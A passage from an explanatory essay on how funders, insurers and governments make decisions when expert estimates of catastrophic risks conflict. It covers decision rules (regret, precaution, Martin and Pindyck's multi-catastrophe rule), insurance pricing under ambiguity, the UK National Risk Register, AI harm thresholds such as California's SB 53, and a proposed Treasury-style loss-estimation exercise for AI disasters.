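The main objection is that it requires weights on the models, and people who disagree about Y disagree about those weights. There is also no agreed way to choose φ for a government. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the formula a foundation in axioms and studies a special case in which people believe that data could reveal the true model. That assumption suits repeated draws from an urn, but a funder might need centuries of data to tell a 1% yearly chance from a 0.1% one.

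Larry Epstein raised a different objection in 2010, using new versions of Ellsberg's experiment that he thought created a paradox for the model. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply, argues that the model handles these cases naturally and that they show its advantages over the worst-case rule. Neither argument makes it easier to choose μ and φ in practice. Both the smooth ambiguity model and the worst-case rule can lead a funder to adopt a plan and then abandon it when the first results arrive, which is awkward for a programme that has to last decades.

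### Minimizing regret

Leonard Savage suggested the regret rule in 1954. As Gilboa and Schmeidler note, it differs from the older rule of minimizing the worst loss. Regret excludes any loss that no available choice could prevent. If the high estimate of Y is right, at least $900 billion will be lost whatever is funded, so that amount doesn't affect regret.

The strongest argument for the rule is that it focuses on the consequences of choosing wrongly and needs no probabilities. It also makes clear how unequal the two possible mistakes in the example are, at $1.9 billion and $98 billion.

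The main objection is that adding an option the funder doesn't pick can change which option it does pick. Suppose the funder could also spend the money on Z, which would lift restrictions on the industry that creates risk Y. Z would have a net benefit of $150 billion if the low estimate is right and a net loss of $60 billion if the high one is.

| Option | Regret if Y costs $1 billion | Regret if Y costs $1,000 billion | Worst regret |
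|---|---|---|---|
| X | $149 billion | $98 billion | $149 billion |
| Y | $150.9 billion | $0 | $150.9 billion |
| Z | $0 | $159 billion | $159 billion |

Adding Z to the list makes the rule rank X above Y, even though Z comes last and X and Y are unchanged. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing options designed to lose. The rule is safer for spotting large mistakes than for choosing among many measures.

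### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Sunstein considers a more practical version of the worst-case rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, officials who can't assign probabilities to the worst outcomes might take elaborate steps against potentially horrific ones. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it made sense to avoid the worst outcome when the chooser can't estimate probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives.

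The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the idea with two options. The first leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the second to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the probabilities are unknown, the second seems sensible, because the extra $50 is not worth the danger of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, so a funder can't invoke the rule against every imaginable disaster.

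Sunstein points out that regulators can rarely gain safety while giving up little. Stopping all dangerous uses of a technology also stops its benefits, and precautions can create risks of their own. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what would be lost by taking the precaution. Regulators can roughly answer both questions even when they don't know the probabilities.

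In one of his examples, a new technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. The worst-case rule would ban it, but few people would give up a possible $2 billion to avoid a loss that small. In the X and Y example, the test supports the precaution, because funding Y gives up at most $1.9 billion and reduces the worst total loss by $98 billion.

The strongest argument for the principle is that it lets officials act on a grave threat before anyone can measure it. The main objection is that the same argument applies to every grave threat at once. Sunstein imagines a society that spends so much on ten, twenty or a thousand uncertain catastrophes that it can't afford protection against very bad events with a 90% chance of happening.

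Applying the worst-case rule to many risks like Y can cost far more than it saves. Suppose there are 1,000 such disputed risks, and the high estimate is right for only one of them. Each measure looks like a good precaution by itself, but together they cost $1,000 billion a year and prevent about $200 billion of losses, half of it from the one risk whose high estimate is right. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the worst-case rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though he finds it attractive under certain conditions.

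### Why passing a cost-benefit test is not enough

Spending on one catastrophe can weaken the case for spending on another even when everyone agrees on the estimates. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption society would permanently give up to do so, and the cost as a permanent tax on consumption. If society faces only one catastrophe, it should pay to avert it when the benefit exceeds the tax.

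In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Society would pay up to 40% to prevent either one while the other still threatens, so preventing either one alone is worth the cost. But it would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Once it has given up 40%, it would pay only another 20 points out of the remaining 60 to prevent the second, or 33%, which is less than the 35% cost. Preventing both is better than preventing neither, but preventing exactly one is best.

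The reason is that a poorer society feels each further tax more. The strength of the effect depends on η, the aversion to risk that also drove the dispute over Weitzman's theorem. Martin and Pindyck convert the benefit w and the tax τ of each catastrophe into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximizes

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

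"Averting Catastrophes" summarizes this as "benefits add, costs multiply". Averting one more catastrophe is worthwhile only if its ratio of benefit to cost, B/K, exceeds 1 plus the sum of the Bs already in the set, so each project funded raises the ratio required of the next.

Choosing the best single project first and then working down the list can miss the best combination. In one example, the first of three catastrophes has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and the other two each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. The first is the best one to prevent alone, with a score of 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the second and third scores 1.41. There is no general shortcut, so an analyst has to compare every combination, 128 of them for seven catastrophes.

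Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes with rough numbers. They convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Events per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost (tax) | Society would pay, η = 2 | Society would pay, η = 4 | Worth preventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | At both |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only at η = 4 |
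| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | At both |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only at η = 2 |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | At both |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only at η = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | At neither |

Each of the seven projects is worth funding on its own at both levels of risk aversion. At η = 2, even the full package is worthwhile, since society would pay 34% of consumption for it and it costs about 16%, but preventing five of the catastrophes is better than preventing all seven. The climate project is left out because its B/K of about 1.2 is below the hurdle of 1.45 set by those five. At η = 4 it is funded, because a rare but very severe loss matters more when people are more averse to risk, and its inclusion helps exclude the bioterrorism and storm projects.

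Martin and Pindyck describe several of their inputs as speculative, and the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism rests on the subjective estimates of a few writers. The table therefore illustrates the rule and isn't a list of priorities. Their formula does show which disputes matter. Once society has decided to prevent a catastrophe completely, its original frequency no longer affects the other choices. Two experts who disagree tenfold about how often mega-viruses would occur should agree on which other catastrophes to prevent, if both would prevent mega-viruses anyway. A dispute about a catastrophe nobody will prevent does affect those choices, because a larger background threat makes society willing to pay more to remove the others.

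The result does not hold if η is 1, or if costs and benefits change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, though Martin and Pindyck find the second assumption less reasonable. In either case, each catastrophe can be judged by its own test. The effect also matters only when projects take a noticeable share of the economy. The $1 billion measures against X and Y would each take about a thousandth of one percent of world output, so a funder can ignore the effect.

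Many small projects can still add up to a large one. Suppose there are hundreds of independent catastrophes, and society would pay 2% of consumption to prevent each one, which would cost 1.5%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should prevent only 17 of the catastrophes at η = 2 and six at η = 4. A government whose separate agencies evaluate projects one at a time has no way to notice when it has funded too many.

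### If the numbers are too unreliable to use

All of these rules need some estimates, even if only a range. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such estimates in policy at all when the risk is human extinction from AI. They think forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none. The second is to reason from a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids, but AI has no such model. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ by factors of a hundred or more.

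They think a good track record doesn't solve the problem. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The second overestimates every event with a probability below 1%, sometimes enormously. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, reliably telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

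They also object on political grounds, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They would accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. For extinction risk, they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

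They are right that these probabilities shouldn't be relied on heavily, and the case against a costly restriction based on one forecast is strong. Their advice that a policy must help even if the risk is negligible is weaker. It is close to the rule of choosing the option with the best guaranteed net benefit. In the example, that rule selects X, and the public loses $98 billion a year if the high estimate of Y was right. One reader similarly argued that the risk could be higher or lower than estimated, and that policies should also help if it is high. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring possible catastrophes because nobody can quantify them could seriously skew an analysis.

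Defenders of using probabilities can add that every decision implies one. A funder who picks X to maximize expected net benefit acts as if the high estimate deserves a probability below 1.9%. Sunstein replies that all choices imply probabilities, even his dogs' choices, and that this doesn't make the probabilities well founded. That is fair, but the funder still has to choose a measure, and critics can at least dispute the implied 1.9% threshold.

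Break-even analysis means working out how likely a risk must be for a measure to be worth its cost. People can often judge whether the risk is more likely than that, even when they can't say how likely it is. Sunstein's example is a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the true figure lies, but the rule is worthwhile even at the low end. The case for the vaccine-capacity programme is nearly as clear, because its benefits would still cover its cost if pandemics were almost 20 times rarer than its proponents assume.

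Break-even analysis can't settle the choice when the plausible range of probabilities includes the threshold. Sunstein suggests that regulators can often say a catastrophe's probability is between, for example, 1% and 5%. If that were the range for the weight on the high estimate of Y, it would include the 1.9% threshold. The analysis also treats the high estimate and the tenth of the loss that the measure prevents as known, although both may be as uncertain as the probability. It compares only the measures on the list, so a funder who chooses between X and Y may still miss a better third one.

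When the range includes the threshold, the funder can compare the cost of being wrong at each end. Picking Y wastes $0.9 billion a year compared with X if the right weight is 1%, while picking X wastes $3.1 billion compared with Y if it is 5%. This favours Y, though much less strongly than the $98 billion regret in the original example. A study of Y is also worth the most when the weight is this close to the threshold.

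## What insurers and governments do with conflicting estimates

Insurers have to quote prices and governments have to make plans even when the experts they rely on disagree. Insurers usually charge more or refuse to cover the risk. Governments tend to report the risk in wide bands or give no number.

### Pricing a disputed hurricane

Before Hurricane Andrew in 1992, insurers priced hurricane coverage mainly from their recent losses. The two decades before Andrew were quiet, with about 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year, compared with 2.2 a year from 1944 to 1991. Several insurers failed after Andrew because they had set their prices and reserves from those quiet years. Catastrophe models then became standard, but their estimates also differ. In 2014 Mao reported that the three leading modelling firms' estimates of insured losses from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane ranged from $54 billion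 to $151 billion.

The disagreement affects the price mainly through the reserve, the money an insurer must hold to survive a very bad year. An insurer that wants to maximize its profit without going bust charges

premium = expected loss + cost of capital × reserve

The models' expected losses can simply go into an average. For the reserve, Dietz and Walker proposed a rule in 2019 that uses only the highest and lowest estimates of a rare loss, such as the 1-in-200-year loss:

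reserve = α × highest estimate + (1 − α) × lowest estimate

Here α measures the insurer's attitude to ambiguity and is unrelated to the tail exponent. At α = 1 the insurer prepares for the most pessimistic model. If the models are spread symmetrically, an insurer with α above 0.5 is averse to ambiguity and one with α below 0.5 is attracted to it.

Ranger and Niehörster published data in 2012 that give 15 different loss curves for about five million Florida homes. The expected loss averages $3.8 billion a year across the curves. If capital costs 10% a year, the rule gives a total premium of $11.3 billion at α = 0.5, which implies reserves of about $75 billion, and $13.6 billion at α = 1, which implies reserves of about $98 billion.

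An insurer that first blends the 15 curves into one would charge less. A frequency blend, which averages probabilities, gives a premium of about $9.8 billion, and a severity blend, which averages losses, gives about $10.5 billion. Both are below the premium at α = 0.5, so the usual blending methods imply little aversion to ambiguity and possibly a preference for it. The frequency blend is lower because it reduces the probability of losses that only the worst model predicts. Suppose that model gives a $98 billion loss a 1-in-200 chance each year and the other 14 give it none. The blended chance is 1 in 3,000, and the insurer no longer reserves for the loss.

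One very pessimistic model accounts for part of this result. Without it, the severity blend nearly matches the rule at α = 0.5 ($10.11 billion compared with $10.07 billion), though the frequency blend is still lower at $9.3 billion. A set of models with an outlier also isn't symmetric, so 0.5 is only a rough dividing line. The finding therefore seems fairly solid for frequency blending and weak for severity blending. A second case, 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica, gives a similar result. A frequency blend there would produce the same premium as α = 0.5 only if the most pessimistic of six damage models had a weight of 69% instead of one sixth.

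Actuaries often add a markup by hand. In a 1992 mail survey by Hogarth and Kunreuther, most of the actuaries who explained their reasoning started from the expected loss, and most of these then adjusted it when told that the probability was ambiguous, for example by adding 25%. To reach the premium at α = 0.5, an insurer would need to raise the frequency-blended price by 15% in Florida and 30% in Dominica, so a habitual 25% markup would be too high in Florida and too low in Dominica.

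### Experts who conflict and experts who are unsure

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested how American actuaries and underwriters price disputed risks. Each participant imagined insuring 1,000 homes against a flood, hurricane or fire that would cause $100,000 of claims per damaged home. Two modelling firms supplied the yearly probability in one of three ways:

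- Both firms said 1%.
- Both firms said it was somewhere between 0.5% and 2%.
- One firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

The insurers charged 25% to 30% more on average for a one-year contract when the probability was ambiguous. Simple averaging explains most of this increase. At a probability of 1%, the expected claim is $1,000 per home. The arithmetic mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which gives an expected claim of $1,250, so an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity would also charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% as the unambiguous case because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, so the size of the apparent penalty for ambiguity depends on which average one treats as neutral.

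Averaging can't explain the other result, because the second and third cases have the same average. For floods and hurricanes, insurers charged 8.5% and 13.9% more when the firms' estimates conflicted than when both firms gave the same range. For house fires they charged 8.3% less. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, which may be why conflict mattered less there. Cabantous and colleagues had expected insurers to charge more for conflict, because experts who contradict each other make a listener suspect that at least one is incompetent, while experts who agree on a wide range suggest that the question is hard. Cabantous had earlier found the same preference for agreed ranges among 78 French actuaries.

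These were stated prices for hypothetical contracts, and the two firms' estimates differed only fourfold. When experts' estimates differ a hundredfold, the choice of averaging method matters far more than any markup in the experiment.

### Insuring losses from AI

For AI there is often no agreed model to blend. *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (EconoFact, 2026) attributes insurers' caution to a lack of reliable data on incidents and a fear that costs could be extremely high. The largest AI companies already have trouble buying as much cover as they want, and some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance also didn't pay all of its $1.5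 billion copyright settlement.

Some insurers have responded by covering AI losses, and others by excluding them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 expressly cover some AI losses. Munich Re, for example, has insured companies since 2018 against declines in AI model performance, and the insurer Coalition covers some of the costs of responding to deepfakes. Six are exclusions, including a standard clause from the insurance data firm Verisk under which general liability policies don't cover injuries or damage arising from generative AI.

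The remaining six are older policies, such as cyber, crime and directors' liability insurance, written without AI in mind. If a criminal uses a deepfake to trick an employee into transferring money, the crime policy may or may not pay. Leung and colleagues call this "silent" exposure, after a similar problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, companies claimed for the damage on policies that didn't mention cyberattacks, and Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to state whether their policies covered such attacks. The AI market seems to be going through the same process. Their comparison relies on insurers' public statements, and the researchers treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound, since a policy's wording can be narrower than its advertising.

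The hardest case for insurers is a failure in an AI model that many companies use, because all of them would claim at once and pooling would offer little protection. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that spreads to many.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, surveyed its members in 2025 because it had no claims data on AI. It wrote 65 scenarios and received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters. Only four scenarios drew enough responses to analyse, and none of those had more than 19.

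| Scenario | Viability (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Overall (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction shuts down a company's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Companies recall defective products that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

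The last column is the product of the other two, but it isn't an expected loss. A viability score of 4 doesn't mean twice the probability of a score of 2, and the size score measures the share of a policy's limit that the loss would use up, whether the limit is $1 million or $100 million. An underwriter therefore can't tell from a score of 10 whether AI advice or AI downtime will cost more money. The averages also hide disagreement among respondents. The downtime scenario's average size score was 2.87, which the association labels "minor", but over a third of respondents expected a loss of about 15% of the limit, and a quarter thought it could use up the whole limit.

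Underwriters also had trouble judging whether their customers use AI, since few insurers ask. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system aviation workers use to report safety problems. The database would help with frequent, modest losses like the four in the survey, but much less with the shared failure, which may not happen until insurers have covered thousands of companies against it.

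### Registers, bands and ranges

The British government published the *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of an internal assessment, in July 2026. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, and rates each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

For each risk, officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible once they set aside highly unlikely extremes. Guidance to departments, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that this stops the government from comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. For the 2023 edition, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the department responsible for a risk also assesses it, and panels of outside experts then challenge the results.

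The likelihood steps are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), these are chances over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for attacks, because threats from people change faster. A cyberattack and a flood on the same step can therefore have different yearly probabilities, since a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, but over five years it is about 1% a year.

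Each of the three middle steps covers a fivefold range, so two estimates that differ tenfold fall on different steps unless both are below 0.2%. The next table converts some of the earlier estimates for solar storms and pandemics into five-year chances.

| Estimate | Chance in five years | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Storm like 1859, Love and colleagues | 5.5% | 5–25% |
| The same, across their range | 2.1–11.4% | 1–5% or 5–25% |
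| Storm in the Lloyd's scenario, five-year reading | 0.7% | 0.2–1% |
| Epidemic like COVID-19, Marani and colleagues, as first published | 8.2% | 5–25% |
| The same, corrected | 3.8% | 1–5% |
| Pandemic like COVID-19, Madhav and colleagues | 10–14% | 5–25% |

The register places both severe space weather and a pandemic on the 5–25% step. Its scenarios don't exactly match the events in the table, particularly for pandemics, where officials assume that up to half the population falls ill, so the comparison is approximate. Love's central estimate and the pandemic estimate from Madhav and colleagues fall well within that step, but the corrected Marani estimate doesn't, and the Lloyd's storm is two steps lower. A planner who sees only the step can't tell that other published estimates would have put the risk on a different one.

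The steps preserve the rough order of the risks and keep readers from treating "3.8%" as a measurement. They lose the most information at the ends of the scale. The lowest likelihood step contains both a 1-in-600 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance. The highest impact step, "catastrophic", has no upper limit, so the failure of a drinking-water system and a pandemic from an unknown pathogen share a square on the grid. Severe space weather also shares a square with very cold weather and snow. The impact score depends mainly on the worst of seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic loss and damage to essential services, so a risk that is disastrous in one way can score the same as one that is disastrous in all seven.

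The register can't provide even a rough expected loss. It gives one scenario per risk, which is a single point on the exceedance curve, and it excludes highly unlikely extremes, the part of the curve that matters most when losses have a heavy tail. This approach is sensible for a hospital planning how many beds it needs, because the hospital has to prepare for something specific, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether floods or pandemics should get the next £1 billion.

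The grid largely leaves out AI. The government treats AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, a slow problem like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. AI appears on the grid only as something that makes other risks worse, for example by letting criminals launch cyberattacks faster and with less skill.

American officials tried to keep more of the numbers in the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security first produced in 2011. It gave low, best and high estimates of each event's frequency and harm. Its defenders argued in 2017 that using one auditable method for every hazard let departments weigh costs and benefits across the whole government. With ranges, a reader can see when the estimates for two risks overlap, which a single square on a grid can't show. But, as with the ransomware estimate, multiplying the two low figures together and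 the two high figures together gives too wide a range for the expected loss, unless the errors in frequency and loss tend to be in the same direction.

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks. RAND's assessment, published in 2024, covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, abrupt climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and gave numbers only where that was feasible. Astronomers can count asteroids, and geologists can date old eruptions, but nobody has a comparable record of nuclear wars or AI catastrophes, and both depend on decisions that people haven't made yet. Leaving out weak numbers avoids false precision, but the risks without numbers are the most disputed, and an official who ranks only the risks that have numbers in effect counts the others as zero.

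### Damage thresholds

Some laws and company policies set a size of loss above which special duties apply, rather than ranking risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks.

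The companies' own thresholds have been much higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, used nearly the same figures. These financial thresholds are at least a hundred times California's, so a $20 billion incident would be catastrophic under the state's law but not under either company's financial definition.

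Thresholds for deaths and money can also imply very different levels of loss. At the American value of $7.2 million per death that Glennerster and colleagues cite, 50 deaths amount to $360 million, about a third of California's financial threshold. At the same value, the threshold of a million deaths used by the panel of 272 AI experts amounts to $7.2 trillion, far more than the panel's financial threshold of $100 billion.

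A threshold works best when everyone can see whether a loss has crossed it. This is easier for a bridge collapse or a poisoned water supply, which happens at a known time and causes damage that can be added up. Cybercrime consists of millions of small losses, and nobody knows the total. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* starts from the baseline described earlier, about $500 billion a year with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased that by 20%, the extra damage would be $100 billion a year, which GovAI considers enough to reach some companies' thresholds. Read strictly, "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which would require an increase of at least 40%.

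The size of the rise that matters depends on the baseline:

| Cybercrime baseline | Damage added by a 20% rise | Rise that adds $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| $1,000 billion | $200 billion | 10% |

At the top of the interval, AI would do $100 billion of damage if it made criminals just 10% more productive. GovAI points out that ordinary efficiency gains could do this without any new kind of attack.

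Nobody could measure such a rise directly, because the extra $100 billion is a ninth of the width of the interval. Repeating the same survey every year would cancel some of the fixed errors, but the surveys are so noisy that the American estimates of identity theft described earlier tripled in two years. If victims report 10% of their losses to the FBI one year and 12% the next, the reported total rises from $16.6 billion to about $20 billion while crime stays the same. Even a real rise of 20% could have a cause other than AI, such as a new payment system that is easy to abuse. AI also helps defenders, so its net effect could be smaller than the criminals' gains, or even negative.

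A company could therefore cross its threshold without knowing, or adopt costly safeguards because of noise in the estimate. GovAI suggests watching indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in employment in the fraud business. These would show whether criminals use AI, but converting them into dollar losses would require a model with the same weaknesses as the ransomware estimate.

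The wording of a threshold can also exclude this kind of harm. SB 53 requires a single incident, and company policies usually focus on single events too, so a million AI-assisted frauds of $100,000 each might not count, although they total $100 billion. GovAI thinks the European Union's code of practice for AI developers may be broader, since it covers "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and could apply to many smaller attacks. A law that counted cumulative damage would need a measurement that doesn't exist. The single-incident rule is easier to enforce but excludes what may be most of the damage.

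### Making insurers price AI disasters

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme under which certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Once a year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack to insurers and asks what it would cost them. Answering has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums.

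The scenarios are very specific. In one reproduced by Carpenter and colleagues, a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to recover. Each insurer estimates the claims on its own policies, and an outside organization adds up the estimates before the Treasury sees them. The total for one modelled attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion.

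The estimates are more useful than another expert panel's would be, because an insurer knows which buildings and businesses it covers. The Treasury adds up losses on separate sets of policies, so two insurers with very different figures can both be right, and it doesn't have to average them. The exercise is also much broader than private ones. An official estimate is that more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version would be worth paying for even for a small chance of improving a billion-dollar decision.

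The main limit of the terrorism exercise is that the Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose in an attack but not how likely the attack is. For AI, the probabilities are the most disputed part. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would calm exaggerated fears because underwriting gives less weight to implausible disasters. The current exercise can't do that, since insurers estimate the losses from an implausible attack as carefully as those from a likely one. In the theoretical version in *Dark Speculation*, underwriters also estimate probabilities, and the proposal needs that step to calm fears.

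Insurers report what their policies would pay, so as more policies exclude AI losses, the reported cost of an AI disaster would fall even if the total damage stayed the same. An AI version should therefore ask for total damage as well as insured losses, although insurers know much less about losses they don't cover.

The answers could also become less independent. The risk analytics firm Moody's is developing a tool that assigns the losses in these scenarios to categories. If most insurers relied on the same commercial model to estimate their losses, 700 answers would share its errors, which would not cancel out in the total. The Treasury also fixes some disputed inputs in advance, such as the week it takes to restore the cloud provider. That makes the answers comparable, but the total doesn't show what a month-long outage would cost. Running each scenario with two recovery times would take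 little extra work and show how much the estimated losses depend on that assumption.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, far beyond anything in the terrorism scenarios. They reply that the damage would still take forms insurers already price, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic, and that in 2001 many people also considered terrorism uninsurable. The first reply seems right for misuse of AI, which would cause familiar kinds of losses by new means. It is less convincing if people lose control of AI systems, because the loss then depends on whether anyone can stop the systems, and no insurer has claims data on that.

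The government also shares terrorism insurers' largest losses in return for their answers. That arrangement is temporary, and Congress had yet to renew it as of September (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). No such arrangement exists for AI, so Congress would have to offer insurers one or compel them by law to answer without it.
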